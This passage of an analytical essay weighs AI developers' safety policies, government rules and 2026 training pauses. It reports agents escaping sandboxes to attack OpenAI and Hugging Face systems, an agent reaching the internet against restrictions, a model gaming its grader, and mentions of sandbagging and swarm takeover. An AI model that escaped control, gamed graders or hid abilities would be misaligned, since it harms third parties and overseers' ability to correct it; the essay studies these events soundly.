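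Anthropic first failed to make that case with Claude Opus 4, which it released on 22 May 2025. In a small trial, it asked people to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make such weapons. But it could not rule this out for Opus 4 as it had for every earlier model, so it released the model with stronger protections, including filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security against theft of the model's weights.

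The trigger moves the burden of proof to the developer only on whether the model needs safeguards. A false alarm about Opus 4 would have cost Anthropic some money, and the filters would have frustrated some biologists by blocking harmless questions. If failing to rule out a danger meant a six-month halt, a company would have a much stronger reason to decide that it could rule the danger out. It would also have room to do so, because none of the three companies' policies sets a numerical threshold for "ruling out" a danger.

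A developer can also meet its burden partly by changing what it has to prove. Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for the model so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company argued, perhaps rightly, that misuse of biological knowledge was more likely to come from many users getting past the filters than from an employee stealing the model.

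OpenAI has used the same reasoning. In July 2025 it applied its biological safeguards to ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can do tasks on a computer, without definitive evidence that the system had reached the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded in August 2026 that it could not rule out its highest level of hacking ability in a forthcoming model, Astra.

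Ruling out a danger gets harder as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that the judgment was becoming more subjective than the company would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which its policy did not require, two weeks before replacing that policy.

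### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, came close to putting the whole burden on the company. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

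The February 2026 rewrite, version 3.0, removed that unconditional commitment. Anthropic argued that if one careful company paused while others continued, it would lose its ability to do safety research, and the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. For each threshold, Anthropic says what the whole industry should have to show, usually by "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. It separately lists what it plans to do itself, and says that it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. It promises to delay development and deployment in only two situations, both involving models able to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research:

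- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

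Suppose a rival is three months behind Anthropic and has poor safeguards. Anthropic has no clear lead, and its competitors do not all have strong safety measures, so neither promise applies. The promises also do not apply if Anthropic cannot tell what its rivals are doing, which is likely because they keep their work secret. The burden of proof therefore falls on those who argue for delay. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to do so, but neither statement obliges it to stop.

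The old promise may have been weaker than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary on the rewrite, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. On this view, the new version describes more honestly what the company would do under pressure. But under the old wording, outsiders could accuse Anthropic of breaking its word if it went ahead without adequate safeguards. That is harder now that the company has promised only to consider stopping.

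In return, Anthropic has to explain itself more fully. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report, in which it must state whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to proceed. If their case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models would pose much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The trust helps choose the board and has no financial stake in Anthropic. Its approval is the closest thing to an outside veto in any of the three companies' policies. But Anthropic doesn't publish a risk report with each new model, so it may seek the trust's approval of the argument only after customers already have the model.

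Later revisions have both strengthened and weakened oversight of the company. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to demand an outside review and to approve the reviewers. In July it committed to disclosing every redaction in a public report. The same revision let it limit the fully unredacted version to as few as 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could read it.

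### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. The second condition requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress it would otherwise have seen. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continues.

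Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in an ordinary year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. Two such years multiply to 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain in one year, rather than 18-fold.

The July revision made the threshold harder to reach in one respect. If AI speeds up research but another obstacle, such as a shortage of chips, slows it down by as much, Anthropic will not count the threshold as crossed, even if progress is dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. The threshold is meant to detect the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration, which a steady overall rate does not show.

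Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, days before it sold shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". If the rule had required an observed doubling, Anthropic could have waited to make the announcement. Accepting a forecast makes the threshold useful as a warning, because much of the time to prepare may have passed by the time a company has measured a sustained doubling.

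But crossing the threshold has modest consequences. If a risk report covers a model that meets the threshold and omits information important for judging the risk, at least one outside expert must review the full version and publish an assessment. The reviewer normally has 30 days from receiving the report and cannot stop the company from proceeding. At this level, Anthropic also plans to collect and analyse records of all critical AI development inside the company and to experiment with much stronger security. It recommends a far more demanding standard for the industry, under which a developer should be able to show that even top state-backed hackers and its own chief executive could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. After crossing the threshold, Anthropic must meet that standard before continuing only if one of its two conditions about competitors also applies.

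### OpenAI's instruction to halt

OpenAI has the most explicit halt rule of the three companies. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself, and sets two thresholds in each area. At "High", a model could make an existing kind of severe harm significantly more likely, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing the model. At "Critical", a model could create a new kind of threat, for example by helping someone design a dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

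OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it can end a halt by specifying the safeguards, putting them in place and judging them adequate. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and may recommend going ahead if it is "confident" that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. A critique posted when this version of the framework appeared, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, says that the sections on safeguards mostly give no level of assurance, and that the framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment". That level would be the standard of proof, and without it a safeguard that stops 90% of attacks and one that stops 99.99% could both be called sufficient.

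The framework is more careful about testing. OpenAI treats each test result as a minimum for what a model can do, because users may later find ways to get more from it. If a model may be hiding its abilities during tests, testers are supposed to find a way around this or assume a cautious upper limit on those abilities.

OpenAI fully tracks a danger only if it can measure it and the harm is plausible, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Other dangers go on a research list with looser rules. In 2025 that list included a model's ability to copy itself and resist being shut down, and its ability to undermine the safeguards placed on it. A danger can therefore escape the strictest rules because nobody yet knows how to test for it, which works against the purpose of making the developer carry the burden when evidence is missing.

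OpenAI's original framework, from December 2023, had a simpler rule for stopping. OpenAI could develop a model further only if its risk after safeguards was "high" or lower, and release it only if that risk was "medium" or lower. The 2025 version dropped the two lowest risk grades and no longer covers political persuasion, which OpenAI now handles through other policies. It also added safeguards against a model acting against its developers' wishes inside the company, before any release.

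OpenAI's Astra model tested the halt rule in 2026. OpenAI paused some work on Astra in August, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company also began rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems it was building. In September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. It released the model two days later with stronger protections (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). OpenAI can thus release a model at the Critical level if it is satisfied with its own safeguards.

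### Google DeepMind's acceptable risk

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, the company assesses whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. It deems the risk acceptable if a model has not reached any of the framework's capability levels. If the model has reached one of the "critical" levels, the company writes a safety case, and an internal governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable before release.

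For dangerous uses by outsiders, such as hacking, Google DeepMind requires these safeguards only for external release. For models that could speed up AI research, it also requires them for high-risk use inside the company. It does not require them for further development in either case. It does consider security against theft when deciding whether development may continue, but it can accept less than its recommended level if it judges the protection adequate, for example because other companies protect similar models no better.

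The framework sets conditions for going ahead but does not explicitly require a halt. The first version, in 2024, was more direct. If a model neared a dangerous level before safeguards were ready, the company said it would pause development or deployment, or take other steps to keep the model from reaching that level without them.

The April 2026 revision also introduced lower warning levels for less severe harm. One applies when a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" that it could significantly undermine human control. The company must then regularly assess the risk, including from important internal uses. Anthropic used a version of this trigger for Opus 4, but Google DeepMind includes it in the definition of the level.

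The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the lower levels and a stricter security standard, but says the new governance section is thin and the framework still depends on internal judgment. Google DeepMind accepts that its assessments will often be partly subjective, and says safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". Under that standard, two officials could reach opposite decisions from the same test results without either breaking the rules.

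### When a rival has weaker safeguards

All three companies' rules let them consider competitors' models. Google DeepMind may treat the extra risk from a release as low if similar models are already available with few safeguards. Anthropic can make the same argument if it discloses the comparison and obtains the extra approvals. OpenAI sets the tightest conditions. To lower its requirements, it must rigorously confirm that a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable protection, announce the change, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

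As in the earlier discussion of rivals, a halt averts less loss if somebody else would cause it anyway. But this reasoning can mislead when several companies use it at once. Suppose five companies offer similar models without safeguards, and any one of these models alone would create a 10% chance of a major attack. A terrorist needs only one, so the other four add almost nothing to the risk. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would barely reduce the danger, even though all five could remove it by withdrawing their models together. OpenAI's requirement to keep its standards above those of the weakest rival slows the race to lower standards but does not end it, since a rival can lower its standards again.

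A law binding all the companies would deal with this directly. Anthropic thinks it would be best for outside bodies to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to putting the burden of proof on the developer. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. The developer can then try to show that its model is an exception, but the presumption stands if its arguments are not good enough.

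A developer that loses the argument takes on extra duties but does not face a ban. It must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that they comply in some other way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, while Meta refused.

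Signatories promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, with a margin for error. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and has to justify them to the Commission's AI Office. This puts the burden on the developer at every stage, including internal development. The commitment is also firmer than the companies' own policies, because an outside body can check whether they have kept it.

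These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can require further safeguards if its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. It can also tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate", and fine the developer if it refuses.

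The Act doesn't say what probability of harm would satisfy either phrase. A serious concern requires less than proof that the model will cause a disaster, but the Commission must still be able to defend its decision in the EU's courts. If the evidence gives no grounds for serious concern, the model stays on sale. The default is therefore closer to the rule for drugs after approval than before it.

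However, the Commission may not have to prove danger to punish a careless developer. If a company cannot show that it tested its model and assessed the risks, it has broken the law even if the model turns out to be harmless. This rule resembles European chemicals law and shares its weakness, which is that sales can continue while officials review inadequate documentation.

The Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the European market. It offers Europeans less protection against a model that a company in San Francisco uses only for its own research. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

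### Trust, verification and fines in American states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires disclosure. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and report on their safety assessments when they release a new model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, so the law covers a stage that outsiders otherwise seldom see.

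*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as a response to the evidence dilemma. Companies design their own precautions, because they have much of the expertise, and public bodies can check their claims. The resulting evidence should then help governments write better rules. SB 53 is a good example of the process rules that Casper and colleagues recommend adopting early.

California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face the main duties. To win, the state's attorney general has to show that the company broke the disclosure rules or its own published framework. The law does not let the state block a model's release, however dangerous the disclosures show the model to be.

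SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes, which in principle turns a promise to halt into a legal duty. But the company may revise that framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can also leave its more ambitious promises out of the framework. Anthropic says it deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) published its own compliance document in May, and says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. A promise that appears only in the voluntary document may therefore be hard to enforce.

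An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have gone further. Before training a model, developers would have needed the ability to shut it down, and they could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The attorney general could have asked a court to intervene before a disaster happened. But the state would still have had to persuade the court that the risk was unreasonable, so even this bill would have left an important part of the burden with the government.

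New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way within a single bill. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it to resemble SB 53, and the amendments removed the prohibition. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Ziosi notes that SB 53 has also inspired a similar law in Illinois.

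### Voluntary tests in Washington

The federal government relies on developers' voluntary cooperation. Under the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers may let the government test their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The draft he declined to sign in May allowed 90 days. Either period could give officials useful warning of a model's hacking ability, but 30 days leaves less time for the slow studies that biological risks require. A White House accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary.

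If government testers find that a model can hack into power stations, the developer has a strong reason to take the finding seriously, because it may want government contracts and will not want the blame for an attack. But under these arrangements, it can legally release the model anyway or refuse the test. Voluntary testing is therefore most useful with developers that are already inclined to be careful.

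### Who can block a model?

Of the American and European rules, only the EU's AI Act gives an outsider, the European Commission, a specific legal power to take a frontier model off the market. The Commission must justify acting, but it does not have to prove that the model is dangerous. The Act does not require developers to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

China requires companies to get permission before they launch generative AI to the public. They must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, who can refuse. The assessment concentrates on the system's output, including its political content, so passing it provides little evidence about whether the model could escape human control or help someone make a weapon. China's rules show that a government can make AI developers prove something before release, and that the content of the required proof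 matters as much as who bears the burden.

| Rule | Who must show what | How convincingly | Which act | Who judges | Can an outsider block a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Anthropic explains whether benefits justify risks | No fixed standard; a "strong argument" is binding only under conditions about rivals | Release and some internal use; development only under those conditions | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No, though the trust must approve reports that rely heavily on rivals' risks |
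| OpenAI's framework, version 2 | OpenAI shows that safeguards are sufficient | Enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Release at High, development at Critical | OpenAI's leaders, overseen by a board committee | No |
| Google DeepMind's framework, version 3.1 | Google DeepMind shows that the remaining risk is acceptable | A safety case at critical levels, with no stated probability | Release and some internal use | An internal governance body | No |
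| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers assess and reduce risks; the Commission justifies intervening | "Serious and substantiated concern" to require safeguards; "necessary and appropriate" to withdraw | Mainly sale in the EU; the Code also covers development | European Commission, then EU courts | Yes, but no approval is needed before release |
| California's SB 53 | Developers disclose their precautions; the state proves a violation | Ordinary civil proof | Release and internal use | Attorney general and courts | No, only fines |
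| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers disclose their precautions; the state proves a violation | Ordinary civil proof | Mainly release | A state office, the attorney general and courts | No, only fines |
| US executive order and White House accord | Nobody has to prove anything | None | Under the order, testing up to 30 days before release | The developer decides whether to take part | No |
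| China's registration rules | The company passes a security assessment | Official tests, mostly of content | Launch to the public | Chinese authorities | Yes, before launch |

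## When warning signs appeared, did AI developers stop?

A written policy is weak evidence of what a company will do when stopping is expensive. The first serious test came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic learned that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. Both companies paused some training and restarted most of it within weeks.

Stopping can mean pausing a training run, delaying a release, or ending a line of development. Developers have delayed or withheld releases over safety concerns. According to *OpenAI Paces the Frontier*, in the newsletter mtslive, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of malicious uses, and held back GPT-4 for seven months of alignment testing. Gizmodo reports that in April 2026 Anthropic said it would not release its Mythos model to the public because of cybersecurity concerns. But a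 company that delays a release can still train the model further and use it internally, so a delay does little to reduce the danger inside the company. According to mtslive, OpenAI had never paused training over safety before the summer of 2026.

### The six-month pause that nobody took

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories, who included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, wanted developers to build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. This would have put the burden of proof on developers. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

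No leading company announced a pause after the letter, and no government imposed one. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, a few months later. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety policies before the end of 2023, and governments met at Bletchley Park. The letter may have helped bring about those steps, but it is not known to have stopped any training. It is also a poor test of whether companies heed warnings, because the signatories relied mostly on forecasts and no company that year had to explain an attack by its own model.

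### Eight weeks of missed signals

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had removed some of the safeguards that protect customers and confined the AI agents to environments without internet access. The agents escaped and attacked OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, the website for sharing AI models, to look for answers to their test questions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model that the company never meant to release. In an outside investigation with the research group Redwood Research, METR (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working alone had communicated with one another, and that 700 of them took part in the attack.

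OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble weeks before the Hugging Face breach. In late May one team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the message board. On-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, wiping the message board as a side effect, and restarted the tests.

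The agents were back on the internet by 8 July and inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. Hugging Face reported an intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. A further alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July and disclosed its role on 21 July.

About eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the decision to stop, because staff took nearly all of that time to recognise the problem. Once they understood the alert of 19 July, they acted the same day. The leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know what the other team had seen in May, so even people inside the company could not fully interpret the evidence.

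The decision of 27 June let the test continue by default, because nobody had shown that the agents were dangerous. OpenAI has since reversed that default for its most severe alerts, so staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company improved its monitors by studying this incident, so the estimate is weak evidence that they would catch a different kind of misbehaviour in time.

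### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running code or using tools with internet access in its research systems, then decided case by case what could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, while smaller runs and tests continued (Fortune, 2026).

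OpenAI also quarantined the weights of the research model behind most of the attack. This was the closest it came to ending a line of development, though it kept developing its other models.

A separate warning concerned Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the attack. On the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability. It announced this the next day and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The company acted without waiting for proof, which is the purpose of a "cannot rule out" trigger. But work that met the requirements continued, even though OpenAI's framework calls for a halt at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

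On 26 August OpenAI wrote that its largest run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. It restarted the run two days later, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. OpenAI had written those requirements and decided for itself that it had met them.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the evidence behind the model's release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack forbidden systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it two days later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited access to the model's strongest hacking abilities and warned that the safeguards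 might interrupt legitimate work.

These are large improvements, but about one trick request in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, so the release also depended on filters and monitoring. The results are even weaker support for restarting the large run, which was meant to produce future versions of Astra. Good behaviour by the current version doesn't show how a more capable one will behave.

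### The second escape

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, an agent in training found a way to send questions to a public chatbot, although it should have had no internet access. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, whereas OpenAI had previously taken weeks to notice a problem. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

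OpenAI paused again, although the harm appears to have been slight. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) reports that the pause covered training, testing and tool-based use of the company's most capable models. OpenAI admitted "a gap in our controls over network restrictions" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). It promised that, before resuming training, it would confirm that it had closed the gap and test the system further by attacking it.

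About four weeks later, on 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how frontier training was resuming. The company had built offline environments for its models and used its strongest models to test whether those environments could be breached. The models found new ways to get out and reach the internet. Finding such weaknesses deliberately is much better than waiting for an accident, although OpenAI was again judging its own work. By November, it was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

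The second pause is the best evidence that the first incident changed OpenAI's behaviour. In June, staff let a test continue after a security alert, but in September OpenAI stopped work on its best models because an agent had asked a chatbot questions. The escape also shows that OpenAI had restarted too early in August, at least for its network controls, since one of the safeguards it had judged good enough failed within a month.

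Better safeguards can make harm less likely without making the model itself behave better. In another case, OpenAI stopped using a model internally after it acted against its users' wishes. Before bringing it back, OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations with new monitoring, which caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be low in severity. The blog thezvi praised OpenAI for pausing and for publishing the details, but objected that a model willing to get around its instructions was still misaligned.

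### What Anthropic slowed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records, where it found the break-ins described earlier. It reported the first three on 30 July. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during another test. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company then paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own hacking tests. For several weeks it also stopped using its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models.

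Anthropic restarted most of this work after building a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape and alerts a person. It kept some training environments out of use until staff could review them or it had a better version of the system. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that the company had previously argued it had no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules.

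Anthropic had also slowed down before any of these incidents became public. In February it noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to please its grader instead of doing the assigned task properly. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. Anthropic threw away three days of training, changed the environments and continued from an earlier copy.

In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing new ones faster than it could check them. During the freeze it found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated those only after fixing them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

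Anthropic later tested whether flawed environments could explain the summer's incidents by training a model on 80 real environments in which models could cheat. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems and tried to evade monitoring. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. This is good evidence that checking the environments is worth the delay. But the company admits that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for too long.

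| Case in 2026 | Warning | Response time | What stopped | For how long | What allowed work to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face attack | Staff saw agents reach the internet in late May; a security alert followed on 19 July | About eight weeks from the first sighting, but the same day as the last alert | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Two weeks for most, until 28 August for the largest run | OpenAI judged that it had met its new requirements |
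| OpenAI, Astra | OpenAI's tests could not rule out Critical hacking ability | One day | Work below the new security standard, and the release | Just under four weeks until release | OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient |
| OpenAI, second escape | Monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes | The model ran for another two and a half hours | Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | About four weeks | New offline environments, which OpenAI's own models had attacked |
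| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Anthropic saw signs of cheating in training | Three days of training lost | Part of one training run | Anthropic repeated the lost training | Changed environments |
| Anthropic, break-ins | Anthropic's search of its records, and the UK AI Security Institute | At least one break-in dated from January | Hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks, longer for some environments | A new blocking system and manual reviews |

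### Employees and a chief executive ask for a slower pace

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Amodei, four other co-founders of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI development, in case the world needs to. This was a more modest request than that of the 2023 letter, since they did not ask anyone to stop. They warned that AI that automates AI research might improve faster than people can understand or control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

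OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The signatures are useful evidence of what insiders believe, because the signatories can see unreleased models and many of them profit from faster progress. But the signatures don't show how common these beliefs are among insiders, because people who disagreed had no reason to sign. Signing also did not commit anyone to a pause. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added a comment that companies should start designing ways to slow down voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

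Amodei went further in his September essay, calling for AI capabilities to improve more slowly, starting immediately. He estimated that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, assuming the agents were about as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable. He thinks such a swarm might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and that the damage could grow from there. He also asked every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

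The estimate may be too pessimistic if alignment improves along with capability, and Astra's test results suggest that some aspects of alignment can. But the escape of 20 September happened after OpenAI had strengthened both its training and its security. If another company took eight weeks to recognise a warning, as happened in the summer, the delay would use up between a sixth and a third of the time Amodei expects to have.

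Amodei wants pacing, but says this does not mean halting training. Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access, much like that of employees, to check its safety practices and report incidents. The evaluators could tell outsiders whether Anthropic had kept its promises, but the role he describes does not include a veto over training. Other parts of his plan depend on agreements among companies and governments.

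### Did the warnings work?

The events of 2026 support those who expected smaller accidents to give people time to act. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, and it led to stricter security, two training pauses at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. OpenAI says its monitoring now uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. One company's disclosure also led another to find its own failures. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the first pause a positive sign. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her view that pacing means companies give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however long the delay.

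Critics can reply that the pauses were short and voluntary, and that the companies decided when they had done enough. If capability doubles every four months, a two-week pause leaves a company's capability only about 8% lower than it would otherwise have been. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Nolan that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing, and the second escape three weeks later supported this view.

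Some people doubt that the incidents were very dangerous. Redwood Research found that OpenAI's agents were trying to get a high score and had no scheme beyond that. The tests encouraged desperate behaviour. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the incident. With the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get, the tendency to attack surrounding systems fell more than a hundredfold.

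Flawed tests explain much of what happened, and the attack is not evidence that OpenAI's products would do the same. But the agents didn't need a scheme to do harm. Some recognised that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised but carried on, while others refused to take part. Companies have to test their most capable models without the usual safeguards to find out what the models can do, so the same conditions will recur with stronger models.

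Others doubt the companies' motives. Nolan observes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to go public and seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety. Announcing that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises its ability. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of hype and of seeking regulation that would protect it from competitors. These are reasons to want outside evidence, which METR and Redwood Research partly supplied. The disclosures also brought OpenAI legal trouble that a publicity campaign would avoid, as Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena about the attack.

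The record is too short to show how companies usually respond to warnings. Suppose three serious warnings led to three pauses. A company that ignored 63% of such warnings would still have about a 5% chance of heeding three in a row. These warnings were also not independent, because the first made both companies more alert to the others.

Outsiders also learn mainly about cases that companies choose to disclose. OpenAI waited weeks before revealing that one of its models had taken over a public wiki page as a message board for agents, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*. An incident that led to no pause and no disclosure would not appear in the count.

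In each of these cases, the company also found something to fix, such as a gap in a network or a flawed training task, and it resumed work once it believed the problem was fixed. No company has yet publicly faced strong evidence of a danger that it did not know how to fix. A pause in that situation would have no obvious end, and the pressure to resume would be much greater.

In August, Heath (2026) suggested in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that investors would have reacted strongly if OpenAI had been a listed company when it announced its pause. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, so its next pause may test that claim.

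## Which proposed rules could stop development in time?

The companies that paused in 2026 decided for themselves when to stop and resume. By the end of the year, lawmakers, companies and campaigners had proposed several kinds of rule that would take part of that decision away from developers. The proposals differ mainly in how much somebody has to prove before development stops. At one extreme, a government must convince a court that a disaster is close. At the other, nobody may build the most powerful systems until scientists agree that it is safe.

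### The government proves danger in court

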